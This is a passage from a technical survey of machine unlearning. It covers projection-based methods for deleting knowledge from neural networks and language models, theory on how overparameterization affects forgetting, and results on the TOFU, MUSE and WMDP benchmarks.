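2. The first trained layer therefore receives the same activation $a$ as before. Its new result is $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa + 0 = Wa$, which is the old result.
3. Everything between one trained layer and the next, such as the attention calculation, is a fixed function. The same input gives the same output.
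4. The next trained layer therefore also receives its old activation, and its weight change gives zero on that activation too. The argument repeats until it reaches the network's output.

The argument holds however long training runs, because if each step gives zero on $a$, so does their sum. It also holds for steps of any size and doesn't ignore curvature. For example, if $x_q$ is the activation entering a layer, every row of the weight change must be a multiple of $(0.6, -0.8)$, and its product with $x_q$ is zero whether the multiple is 0.001 or 1,000. The stored activations also stay accurate, unlike OGD's gradients, because the retained inputs keep producing them.

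Belieni and colleagues list the conditions:

- **The applied step must be the projected one.** Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each entry of a gradient separately. It could turn the row $(0.6, -0.8)$ into $(1, -1)$, which changes the response to $x_q$ by 0.2. The projection therefore has to come after this rescaling, and after weight decay.
- **The projection must cover all trainable weights.** Biases, word embeddings and normalisation parameters have to stay frozen. If the network uses one matrix in two places, the projection has to respect the activations in both.
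- **All of the retained input's activations must lie inside the protected subspace.** For a language model, this means every layer and every word position.

Their own experiments relax all of these conditions, so the protection is only approximate. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee only prevents change from the original model, and the result may still differ from the retrained model.

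### Projecting a deletion step

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies projection to deletion. Its method, GU, protects loss gradients and can be added to existing deletion methods.

Let $g_i$ be the loss gradient of retained example $i$. To first order, an update $\Delta\theta$ changes that example's loss by $g_i^\top\Delta\theta$. The method starts from the fact that these changes are all zero exactly when $\Delta\theta$ is orthogonal to every $g_i$, and so to the subspace the gradients span.

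Zhou and colleagues state this in a geometry that matches the optimiser. They measure lengths and angles with $\langle u, v\rangle_H = u^\top Hv$, where $H$ is a positive definite matrix, so the gradient $g_i$ becomes $H^{-1}g_i$. Since $\langle H^{-1}g_i, \Delta\theta\rangle_H = g_i^\top\Delta\theta$, the set of safe updates is the same for every $H$, and $H$ affects only which safe update is steepest.

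If the columns of $U$ are the retained gradients in this geometry, the projector onto the safe directions is

$$P_\perp = I - U(U^\top HU)^{-1}U^\top H,$$

and the ideal update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \rho\left[P_\perp H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{forget}} + (I - P_\perp)H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{retain}}\right],$$

with step size $\rho$. The first term deletes without changing the retained loss to first order, and the second lowers the retained loss. Zhou and colleagues prove that no other safe direction lowers the forget loss faster for a given length of step. If the update uses only the first term, the retained loss can rise by at most an amount proportional to $\rho^2$ and to a bound on the curvature.

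In practice, each step of the algorithm goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the combined forget and retain loss of whichever deletion method GU is supporting.
2. On some retained text, compute the gradient of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. Rescale this gradient with Adam's running average of squared gradients.
3. If the rescaled gradient contains enough that is new, add the new part to a small set of protected directions.
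4. Recover the forget gradient by subtracting the retain gradient from the combined one, rescale it, and remove its part along the protected directions.
5. Add back the part of the retain gradient that lies along the protected directions, undo the rescaling, and pass the result to Adam.

The projection covers only the last few transformer blocks, the final normalisation and the output layer.

This algorithm departs from the theorem in several ways. The KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero, so the projection has no direction to protect at the first step. Adam also rescales the gradient after the projection, so the applied step is generally no longer orthogonal to the retained gradients.

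Step 4 of the algorithm also seems to contain a sign error. This step puts back some of what the algorithm has just removed, up to half the size of what is left. Zhou and colleagues intend to put back only components that help the retained data, but the printed rule selects components on which the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs. Stepping against the forget gradient along such a component raises the retained loss, so the printed rule restores the harmful components. Unless the code does the opposite, the experiments test a heuristic inspired by the theorem more than the theorem itself.

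### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

The heuristic often works well. On TOFU, Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight deletion methods and used them to delete 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors from Llama models of three sizes. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word given its beginning. Extraction strength on retained authors rose in 66 of the 72 combinations. On the authors to be forgotten, it fell in 38, stayed the same in 13 and rose in 21. They also measured privacy and general utility. In 29 combinations, GU made none of the four measures worse.

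The table gives some of the results for the model with 3 billion weights when it is trained to forget 10% of the authors. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the forbidden words.

| Method | Retained authors, without GU | With GU | Deleted authors, without GU | With GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
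| Original model | 0.87 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SimNPO | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| UNDIAL | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With UNDIAL, GU prevented most of the damage relative to the original model. With gradient difference and NPO, the model still lost most of the knowledge it was meant to keep. GU made no difference with weighted gradient ascent.

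The theory doesn't explain why SimNPO forgot more with GU than without it. Removing part of a gradient should slow the deletion or leave it unchanged. One possible reason is that step 5 also discards part of the retain gradient, so the retain loss counteracts the deletion less.

Another result fits poorly with the geometric explanation. On the smallest model, SimNPO left an extraction strength of 0.28 on the deleted authors. Adding GU lowered this to 0.12, whether it protected one direction or 32, and general utility was almost the same either way. One direction can hardly represent everything the model knows about the retained authors, so the improvement does not seem to depend on protecting that knowledge in detail. GU added little to the running time, between 1.3% and 3.0%.

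The results on MUSE were mixed. Before Llama-2-7B was trained to forget the Harry Potter books, its answers on retained material scored 0.69 on ROUGE, which measures overlap with the correct answers. SimNPO lowered the score to 0.51 without GU and 0.60 with it. Gradient difference lowered the score to zero with or without GU.

Protecting retained knowledge with GU can undo some of the deletion, as happened on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The original Zephyr-7B answered 44.5% of these questions correctly and scored 58.5% on MMLU. Weighted gradient ascent reduced both scores to about 25%, the level of guessing. Adding GU raised MMLU to 55.0%, but accuracy on the hazardous questions rose back to 38.2%. Gradient difference gave a better compromise. Adding GU to it lowered the hazardous score from 24.2% to 23.8% and raised MMLU from 47.7% to 49.4%, still nine points below the original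 model.

Zhou and colleagues did not compare GU with other projection methods, which they considered too computationally demanding for language models or designed for a different setting. Their results therefore can't show whether it is better to protect loss gradients or activations.

### Null-space methods for language models

Several recent methods protect activations instead, and some come much closer to meeting the conditions for exact protection. An important forerunner is AlphaEdit, which changes individual facts in a language model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* describes AlphaEdit as projecting each edit into the null space of the knowledge to be preserved. Later work used AlphaEdit for deletion by replacing a fact with a refusal or an empty answer.

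*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* introduces UUE, a method that doesn't use a replacement answer. UUE inserts an extra matrix, initially the identity, after the feed-forward part of some transformer blocks. For each activation from the forget set, it finds a small addition that would make the original answer more likely, then uses the negative of the resulting activation as the target. A formula gives the best change to the matrix within the approximate null space of the retained activations.

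UUE applies this change directly, without an optimiser such as Adam, and leaves every other weight alone. The only condition it fails to meet exactly is the one about activations, and there the error has a bound. Let $A_r$ contain the retained activations as columns, and let $\gamma$ be the eigenvalue threshold for the approximate null space. Then

$$\|\Delta W A_r\| \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta W\|,$$

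where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If $\gamma$ is 0.01 and the weight change has size 1, the layer's responses to all the retained activations together move by at most 0.1. (This holds for one layer. If an earlier layer has already shifted the activations slightly, the later ones no longer receive exactly what $A_r$ contains.) A lower threshold gives a tighter bound but leaves fewer directions for deleting anything, and activations from the forget set that lie entirely outside the null space can't change at all.

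Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, build the projection into LoRA. Ordinary LoRA adds $BAh$ to a layer's response to the activation $h$, where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices. Their version adds $BAP^\perp h$, up to a scaling factor, where $P^\perp$ removes the component of $h$ along the main directions of the retained activations. These directions span the protected subspace, and the added term is zero for any activation inside it, however Adam changes $A$ and $B$. This avoids the problem of rescaling after projection.

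The method also trains the model to give a specific safe reply to each forbidden question. On WMDP, Ju and colleagues report accuracy on hazardous questions close to guessing, and better scores than other methods on MMLU as a whole and on the subjects nearest to the deleted ones. But the method combines the projection with safe replies and a retain loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection.

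*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first looks for the layers where the model stores the unwanted knowledge. It adds noise to a question, then restores one component's activations at a time to see which bring back the right answer. Training then pushes the chosen layers' activations for the forget data away from their original values, while a relaxed null-space projection filters the gradients. Fang and colleagues report nearly complete removal, with utility losses of 3.1% on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP.

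*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same geometry without changing any weights. It adds a correction to the model's activations as the model reads a question, and a null-space projector makes this correction almost zero for questions about retained knowledge. On TOFU and MUSE, the paper reports almost no loss of utility and forgetting at least as good as that of established methods. But the knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can recover it by switching the correction off.

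The two-phase method of Cheng and colleagues first raises the loss on the forget set while preserving accuracy on retained examples that have little to do with it. It then uses gradient projection to restore accuracy on closely related retained examples without undoing the deletion. A penalty based on the Wasserstein-2 distance, a measure of how far one distribution has to move to match another, regularises this second phase. Cheng and colleagues report better retention and more faithful removal than existing methods across several datasets and types of network.

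### Where the damage goes

In the three-vector example, subtracting the projected step $(0.36, -0.48)$ from the weights lowers the output on $x_f$ by only 0.36. Lowering it by 1, as the unprojected step $(1, 0)$ did, requires multiplying the projected step by 2.78. The resulting step, $(1, -1.33)$, is 1.67 times as long as the unprojected one. It doesn't change the output on $x_q$, but it raises the output on $x_d$, which the unprojected step did not change, by 1.33.

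Projection has increased the total damage here. The squared changes on $x_q$ and $x_d$ add up to 0.64 without projection and 1.78 with it, and the entire 1.78 comes from the unprotected example.

Deleting first and repairing afterwards, as Cheng and colleagues do, produces the same total weight change in this example, $(-1, 1.33)$. The unprojected step lowers the output on $x_q$ by 0.8. To restore that output without bringing back $x_f$, the repair has to move the weights along $(0, 1)$. Each unit of movement in that direction raises the output on $x_q$ by only 0.6, so the weights have to move by 1.33.

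The update doesn't do damage at every unprotected input. The table adds two more examples, one close to $x_q$ and one on the other side of $x_f$, at the same distance from it as $x_q$.

| Input | Change in output without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| $x_f = (1, 0)$, deleted | −1 | −1 |
| $x_q = (0.8, 0.6)$, protected | −0.8 | 0 |
| $(0.7, 0.71)$, unprotected | −0.7 | +0.25 |
| $(0.8, -0.6)$, unprotected | −0.8 | −1.6 |
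| $x_d = (0, 1)$, unprotected | 0 | +1.33 |

The input close to $x_q$ shares most of $x_q$'s protection. The one on the other side of $x_f$ loses twice as much as it would have without projection, even though it is exactly as similar to the deleted example as $x_q$ is. With projection, the damage therefore depends on both an input's similarity to the forget set and how it relates to the protected examples.

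With only two weights, the step has only one direction left, and protecting $x_d$ as well would make the deletion impossible. A large network has many more directions, so the shift need not be this severe. The longer step is still a risk, because if an unprotected input points in a random direction, the expected square of the change in its output grows with the square of the step's length, here by a factor of 2.78.

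The choice of retained examples therefore matters even more with projection than with an ordinary retain loss. If Li and colleagues had projected the updates that delete virology knowledge away from the activations on their Wikipedia retain set, introductory virology might also have been protected, like the third input in the table, or it might have lost more than it did without projection, like the fourth. The MMLU average could have improved either way.

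## Does a larger network leave room to delete without damage?

Projection harmed $x_d$ because the network had only two weights, so the deletion could change them in only one direction. Keeping $n$ retained outputs fixed to first order puts $n$ linear conditions on the update. A larger network with $p$ weights therefore has at least $p-n$ independent directions that satisfy all the conditions. With 7 billion weights and a million retained answers, more than 99.9% of the directions remain available for the deletion.

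Adding a third weight makes a harmless deletion possible, but the retain set doesn't determine which update achieves it. Let $x_f = (1,0,0)$ and $x_q = (0.8,0.6,0)$ as before, and add a neighbour $x_u = (0.8,0,0.6)$, which is just as similar to $x_f$ but is missing from the retain set. Every update of the form $(-1,\,1.33,\,t)$ lowers the output on $x_f$ by 1 and doesn't change the output on $x_q$. The output on $x_u$ changes by $-0.8+0.6t$, so setting $t=1.33$ would leave it unchanged too. But the smallest of these updates has $t=0$ and lowers the output on $x_u$ by 0.8, as much as plain gradient ascent would.

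A large network also has fewer free directions than it seems to. Keeping the score of one answer fixed takes one condition, but keeping the probabilities of all possible next words fixed can take nearly one condition for each word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000, about 219,000 word positions, roughly the length of two novels, could produce 7 billion conditions.

Methods that protect activations can run out of room much sooner. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each row of the weight change has 4,096 entries, and every independent retained activation puts a condition on each row. Once there are 4,096 independent activations, which about ten pages of text could supply, any nonzero weight change alters the layer's output for at least one of them.

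### Random tasks in many dimensions

A model is overparameterized if it has enough weights to fit its training data in many ways. Goldfarb and Hand (2022), in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, proved that overparameterization can make forgetting small in linear regression. In their setting, $d$ hidden variables determine the correct answer, and the model sees $p$ noisy features that mix those variables at random. The new task keeps the answers but randomly rotates all the inputs. The model trains on $n$ examples of each task with gradient descent until it fits them exactly.

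If $n$ is at least $d$ and $p$ is at least $17n$, then with high probability the error on fresh examples of the old task rises by at most

$$\left(66\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}+\frac{12}{p\nu}\right)E_0.$$

Here $E_0$ is the error of a model that always outputs zero, and $\nu$, which must be at least $1/p$, measures how strongly the hidden variables appear in the features relative to the noise. The bound approaches zero slowly as $p$ grows. Its first term drops below $E_0$ only when the model has more than 4,356 weights per example.

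The simulations are more encouraging than the bound. With 20 hidden variables and 100 examples, forgetting decreased as the number of weights rose to 2,000. Goldfarb and Hand also trained networks on ten shuffled versions of MNIST. Widening the two hidden layers from 400 to 3,600 units gave a good part of the improvement achieved by two established continual-learning methods.

Their explanation is that a random rotation in many dimensions leaves a vector nearly orthogonal to its original direction, so the two tasks depend on almost separate directions. Deletion rarely has this advantage, because the similarity between the forget set and its neighbours is not random.

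Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, varied size and similarity separately. Their new task rotates the inputs only within a random subspace that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the $p$ dimensions, so $\alpha=0$ means identical tasks and $\alpha=1$ a complete rotation. The old task can have any inputs, provided that some linear model fits its answers exactly. If it has $d$ independent examples and $\beta = 1-d/p$, the worst-case expected forgetting is

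$$\begin{aligned}F=\alpha\big[&2+\beta(\alpha^3-6\alpha^2+11\alpha-8)+\beta^2(-5\alpha^3+22\alpha^2-30\alpha+12)\\&+\beta^3(5\alpha^3-18\alpha^2+20\alpha-6)\big],\end{aligned}$$

plus a term that shrinks like $1/p$. The scale is one on which an untrained model has an error of at most 1. Without the small term, the formula gives:

| Weights per independent example | $\alpha=0.25$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.75$ | $\alpha=1$ (unrelated) |
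|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Some spare weights reduce forgetting at every level of task similarity, but going from ten to a hundred weights per example reduces it further only when the tasks are dissimilar. At $\alpha=0.5$, forgetting stays at 0.06 however large the model becomes.

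As the model grows, the formula approaches $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$. With one example per task, $1-\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs, and $\alpha$ is the gap between the new target and the current output. Damage therefore equals the squared cosine times the squared gap, as in the earlier rule. Extra weights remove the overlap that random inputs have by chance, but not the overlap that comes from real similarity.

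The formula agrees with a small experiment in which Goldfarb and colleagues shuffled the pixels in a central square of each MNIST digit, which is 28 pixels wide. A network with 400 units per layer forgot the most when the square was between 16 and 24 pixels wide. With 20 units per layer, fully shuffled digits caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones.

Both theorems keep the same answers for the new task, but a developer deleting knowledge wants a different answer. The damage is then $\cos^2\theta$, by the earlier argument for one deleted and one retained example, so extra weights reduce it only if they widen the angle. There is little reason to expect the angle to keep widening as the network grows. In the infinitely wide networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, the kernel, which determines the angle, depends only on the inputs and the architecture, so the angle between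 two similar questions settles at a fixed value instead of approaching 90 degrees.

### When the original model already fits

Extra weights also make it easier for a model to retain knowledge that should be deleted. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, studied deletion by fine-tuning on the retained data alone, in linear regression with more weights than examples. This method moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the retained examples. The original weights already fit them, so the weights don't change, and the loss on the examples to be deleted stays at zero. This holds whether the retained examples and those to be deleted use separate input features or share some.

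Fine-tuning changes real networks a little. After Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier to forget one class, it still correctly classified 91.6% of the deleted training images, while a classifier retrained without those images got none right.

In the linear model, the remedy is to set the weights for the deleted examples' features to zero before fine-tuning. If the deleted and retained examples share no features, the result has the same losses as the retrained model. If they share features, keeping the shared weights leaves the loss on the retained data at zero. Setting those weights to zero as well can cause damage, which fine-tuning repairs only to the extent that its examples cover the retained data.

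In a real network, nobody knows which weights serve which feature. Ding and colleagues therefore freeze the weights with the largest loss gradients on retained data, then train the rest on the forget set with random labels. An older method, SalUn, instead trains the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. After deleting one CIFAR-10 class, Ding and colleagues' method kept 99.69% accuracy on retained training images, and SalUn kept 99.47%. The difference is smaller than the spread between runs, so it is weak evidence that protecting shared weights helps.

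*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) shows that methods based on loss gradients have the same difficulty. If the model fits every training example exactly, these gradients are all zero, so using them to raise the loss on the forget set or lower it on the retain set leaves the weights unchanged. Language models seldom fit their data this exactly, so gradient ascent does change their weights. The theorem also doesn't apply to training on random labels, because the new labels introduce errors and therefore nonzero gradients.

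### The simplest model that fits

Since many models fit the retained data, including the original one, Block and colleagues define the ideal deletion as the simplest of them:

$$\theta_r=\arg\min_\theta R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\theta,x_i)=y_i\ \text{ for every retained example.}$$

$R$ measures complexity, for example by the length of the weight vector. Solving this directly would amount to retraining. Block and colleagues start from the original weights $\theta^*$ instead and look for a change $\Delta$ that solves

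$$\min_\Delta\ R(\theta^*+\Delta)+\hat R(\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\nabla f(\theta^*,x_i),\Delta\rangle=0.$$

The condition keeps retained outputs fixed to first order, as Orthogonal Gradient Descent does. The extra penalty $\hat R$ discourages large changes, for which the first-order condition is inaccurate. Unlike the projection methods described earlier, this method never uses the forget set. It removes whatever the retained outputs don't depend on, which should also remove the deleted examples' influence.

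For a linear model, the result is exact and needs no extra penalty. If the original model is the shortest weight vector that fits all the data, the retrained model is its projection onto the span of the retained inputs. Suppose a model with two weights has learned to output 1 for both $x_f=(1,\,0)$ and $x_q=(0.8,\,0.6)$, which gives $\theta^*=(1,\,0.33)$. Deleting $x_f$ means projecting $\theta^*$ onto $x_q$, which gives $(0.8,\,0.6)$. The output on $x_q$ is still 1, but the output on $x_f$ falls only to 0.8, because the two inputs are similar and fitting $x_q$ alone produces most of the output on $x_f$. The projection therefore removes all of the example's influence while leaving most of the knowledge in the model.

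The result depends heavily on which examples the retain set contains. Suppose the three-weight model has learned to output 1 for $x_f$, $x_q$ and $x_u$. If the developer's retain set contains both neighbours, $x_q$ and $x_u$, their outputs stay at 1 and the output on $x_f$ falls only to 0.98. If it contains only $x_q$, the output on $x_u$ falls to 0.64, which is lower than the 0.8 on $x_f$. Under the definition, everything missing from the retain set should be removed. That is right when the retain set is all the other training data, but the retain set for a language model is a small sample.

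The guarantees get weaker for deeper models. In a network with several layers but no non-linear units, the solution is exact if the penalty allows only the first layer to change. In a two-layer network with non-linear units, Block and colleagues let $R$ count the active hidden units and change only the output weights. The resulting network still fits the retained data and uses no more hidden units than there are retained examples. They then remove the unused units and conclude that the network shows no trace of the deleted data. This conclusion seems too strong, because the remaining units keep the weights they learned from all the data.

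MinNorm-OG, the practical algorithm, repeats three steps:

1. Compute the output gradients of some retained examples.
2. Split the weights into the part that lies in the span of these gradients and the remainder. Multiply the remainder by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large changes.
3. Take an ordinary training step on retained examples to repair errors.

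Step 2 is weight decay restricted to directions that the sampled outputs don't depend on. In many rounds of the experiments, $\lambda$ was infinite, which left only ordinary fine-tuning.

In one test, a small network had learned a sine curve along with some false points at a height of 1.5, and then had to forget them. After 1,000 passes through the data, the largest error on the curve was typically 0.84 with MinNorm-OG, 1.58 with fine-tuning on the true points, and about 1,700 with gradient ascent. MinNorm-OG did best, but a model that always output zero would have had a largest error of 1.

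Another test used coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. Colour identified the digit in the retained images but was mismatched in the forget set. A model retrained on the retained images would classify by colour and ignore shape, so Block and colleagues scored each method by how often the unlearned model followed colour. With 1% of the retained images and five passes, the median score was 100% for MinNorm-OG, 90% for a mixture of ascent and descent, and 80% for SCRUB, which trains the model to match the original's predictions on retained data and depart from them on the forget set. After ten passes, all three reached 100%. This is complete success if the goal is to match the retrained model, but the unlearned models have lost the original's ability to tell a 0 from a 1 by shape.

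In a third test, models had to forget every colour but grey while still identifying the object in the picture. MinNorm-OG balanced the two goals best, though every method lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. None of the tests involved a language model.

### What a projected update cannot reach

Projection also limits the deletion itself. As *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* points out, if $N$ projects onto the approximate null space of the retained activations, a projected weight change $E$ satisfies $E=EN$. Its effect on a forget activation $a$ is therefore

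$$Ea=E\,Na,$$

so only $Na$, the part of the activation outside the protected subspace, can do anything. Let $a$ have length 1 and $Na$ have length $s$. To move the layer's response to $a$ by a distance $c$, the weight change needs a size of at least $c/s$.

The paper's bound on the retained side was $\sqrt\gamma\,\|E\|$, where $\gamma$ is the eigenvalue threshold. With the smallest sufficient weight change, the combined movement of the retained responses can then be as large as $c\sqrt\gamma/s$. For $\gamma=0.01$ and $c=1$:

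| Length $s$ outside the protected subspace | Angle to the subspace | Weight change needed | Limit on combined retained movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37° | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 6° | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 100 | 10 |

In the last row, the guarantee allows ten times as much change on the retained inputs as the deletion achieves on the forget inputs. It doesn't cover unprotected inputs, where such a large weight change could do far more harm. The number of weights doesn't appear in the calculation, so a wider layer helps only if it gives the forget activations a larger component that the retained activations don't share.

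A network seems to have enough room to delete invented authors without much damage to what it should keep. The paper used its method, UUE, to delete two invented authors in the TOFU benchmark from a small language model, Phi-1.5B. Overlap with the deleted answers fell from 0.953 to 0.318. A threshold ten times lower gave nearly the same result (0.332). A threshold ten times higher didn't improve forgetting and lowered overlap with the correct answers about retained authors from 0.923 to 0.908.

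Hazardous biology was harder to delete. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions fell only from 64.5% to 37.0%, while accuracy on related MMLU subjects fell from 60.8% to 48.7%. Heavy overlap could explain both the incomplete deletion and the damage, but so could a retain set that covered those subjects poorly. The paper didn't measure how much of the forget activations lay outside the protected subspace.

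### Do larger networks fare better in practice?

Extra width seems to help in image classifiers. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025), Alon and Dar ran nearly 65,000 deletions on networks of up to 21 different widths, retuning five unlearning methods for each width. Networks wide enough to fit at least 99.9% of their training images were usually best at combining deletion with test accuracy.

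To see where the predictions changed, they also took flat slices through the space of possible images, each passing through three training images, one of them deleted. They compared the predicted labels at 2,500 points per slice before and after deletion. Wide networks tended to change their labels near the deleted images and keep them elsewhere, while narrow networks did this less well. But when the deletion method trained only on retained images, wide networks often kept the deleted labels, as Ding and colleagues' theorem would predict.

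But Alon and Dar deleted between 200 and 1,000 individual images, which a wide network can memorise one by one. They also defined "near" as close in pixel values. Two photographs of different couches may be far apart by that measure, so the experiment doesn't show how deletion affects images with similar content.

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) report that whether width reduces forgetting also depends on how much the network's features change during training. They trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10 in sequence and compared two ways of scaling the weights and step sizes with width. Forgetting fell as width grew under the scaling that makes activations change less in wider networks. When the scaling kept that change the same at any width, extra width beyond a certain point made almost no difference to forgetting.

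One group found that wide networks forget less, and another found that this advantage disappeared with longer training. Graldi and colleagues help to explain the disagreement by showing that longer training with fairly large steps changes the kernel more. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) finds that width helps when the kernel stays nearly constant and training stops early. If these results carry over to deletion, width should help more with a short, gentle update than with a long run of gradient ascent.

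Studies of ordinary further training in language models disagree about how size affects forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) finds no consistent relation between the two for most abilities, although smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models trained on less text are easier to fine-tune, and that limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting. This suggests that forgetting depends on the number of weights relative to how much the model has already learned, as in Goldfarb and colleagues' formula. A large model trained on correspondingly more text may therefore have no more room than a small one.

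*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compares deletion across model sizes. Two methods brought measures of forgetting to a similar level at every size, and the larger models had higher utility afterwards. But larger models usually start with higher utility, so this doesn't show that they lost less of it. Before deletion, doubling a model's size raised exact reproduction of the target text by about 20%, but raised recall when questions were paraphrased by only 8%.

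The results for Yi-34B-Chat in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* show why it is hard to attribute low damage in a large model to projection. UUE lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 75.3% to 45.2% and on MMLU from 72.6% to 71.0%. RMU, which uses no projection, had almost the same MMLU accuracy, 70.6%, though it removed less of the hazardous biology knowledge.

Extra size should help most with material that a network can store separately from everything else, such as a mislabelled photograph, an invented author or a passage memorised word for word. But introductory virology shares much of its content with hazardous virology. Some update to a larger model may well remove the hazardous material and keep the introductory material, but a developer cannot use a retain set of general Wikipedia text to distinguish that update from one that removes both.

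## Where do the guarantees of projection break down?

Projection methods for large models only approximate the conditions for exact protection. They work from a sample of retained text, protect only its strongest directions, or rely on gradients that are accurate only near the original weights. The remaining damage depends on how sensitive the retained answers are to these errors, how far the weights move, and how well the sample represents the model's knowledge. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where the new data supply correct answers, so we can only infer that it applies to deletion.

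### When the retain gradient is zero

Since loss gradients are close to zero in a well-trained model, a method that protects the average retain-loss gradient has little to protect. Suppose a linear model fits $x_q=(0.8,\,0.6)$ exactly and its loss is half the squared error. The retain gradient is zero, so every update counts as orthogonal to it, including the step $\Delta=(-1,\,0)$ that deletes $x_f=(1,\,0)$. This step lowers the output on $x_q$ by 0.8 and raises its loss by 0.32. In the expansion

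$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta+\Delta)\approx L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)+\nabla L_{\text{retain}}^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta,$$

the whole rise comes from the last term. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and here it equals $x_qx_q^\top$. Protecting the output gradient $x_q$ would have made this term zero, but protecting the loss gradient does nothing.

Most directions in a trained network have very little curvature, so a random update would do little harm. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that real updates fall disproportionately along the high-curvature directions. They trained image networks on one task and measured how much of the first update for a new task lay along each eigenvector of the old task's Hessian. Nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay in the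 0.06% of directions with the most curvature. This happened even when the old task was to classify photographs and the new one was to judge the sentiment of sentences, so similar data can't be the only cause.

They summarise the effect in a factor $\alpha$, which compares the harm from an update with the average harm from random updates of the same length. If the old task's loss is at a minimum and the network has $p$ weights, then to second order

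$$F\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{p}.$$

The new-task updates had an $\alpha$ of around 1,000, compared with about 1 for a random update. A first-order estimate missed most of the forgetting and sometimes predicted that the old task's loss would fall.

### Why updates find the sensitive directions

Peng and colleagues trace the effect to the low rank of trained weights. In a network made only of matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, the new task's gradient for layer $i$ is

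$$G_i=(W_L\cdots W_{i+1})^\top\,E\,X^\top\,(W_{i-1}\cdots W_1)^\top,$$

where $X$ contains the new inputs and $E$ the errors on them. The old outputs depend on layer $i$ through the same two products of matrices. Training with weight decay leaves these products with a few strong directions and many weak ones. The products therefore push the new gradient into the few directions to which the old outputs are most sensitive, almost regardless of the new data.

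They derive an approximate lower bound on $\alpha$ for the first step on a randomly rotated version of the old task. If the old task has 784 inputs and ten equally strong directions, the bound is 0.5 with one layer, 78 with two and 118 with three. This is a problem for the theory of interference, because many of its theorems concern linear models with a single layer, where the effect doesn't occur. But the proof covers only networks without non-linear units.

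Standard projection addresses only half of the problem. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) and null-space training multiply $G_i$ on the right by a projector $F_i$ that removes the old activations' main directions, but they do not change the product on the left. In the first layer, the product on the right is the identity, so all the concentration comes from the left. In one experiment, null-space projection reduced $\alpha$ only from about 1,000 to about 100.

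The left side of the update, $G_i$, would not matter if the projector removed the retained activations completely. Let $a$ be a retained activation entering the layer, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the layer's output. A projected update $G_iF_i$ changes the model's output by about $\delta^\top G_iF_ia$. If a tenth of $a$ remains after projection, the damage depends on how strongly $G_i$ connects that remainder to $\delta$.

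Their remedy, backGP, adds a second projector $B_i$ on the left to remove the main directions of the gradients backpropagated from old examples to the layer's result. The change in output becomes $(B_i\delta)^\top G_i(F_ia)$, so if each projector leaves a tenth of its vector, only about a hundredth of the original effect may remain. The table compares GPM with and without backGP. Both versions also used a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthogonal.

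| Tasks learned in sequence | Final accuracy, GPM | With backGP | Points forgotten, GPM | With backGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 80.2 | 86.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 77.6 | 89.8 | 14.9 | 0.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | 63.5 | 72.7 | 13.6 | 0.1 |

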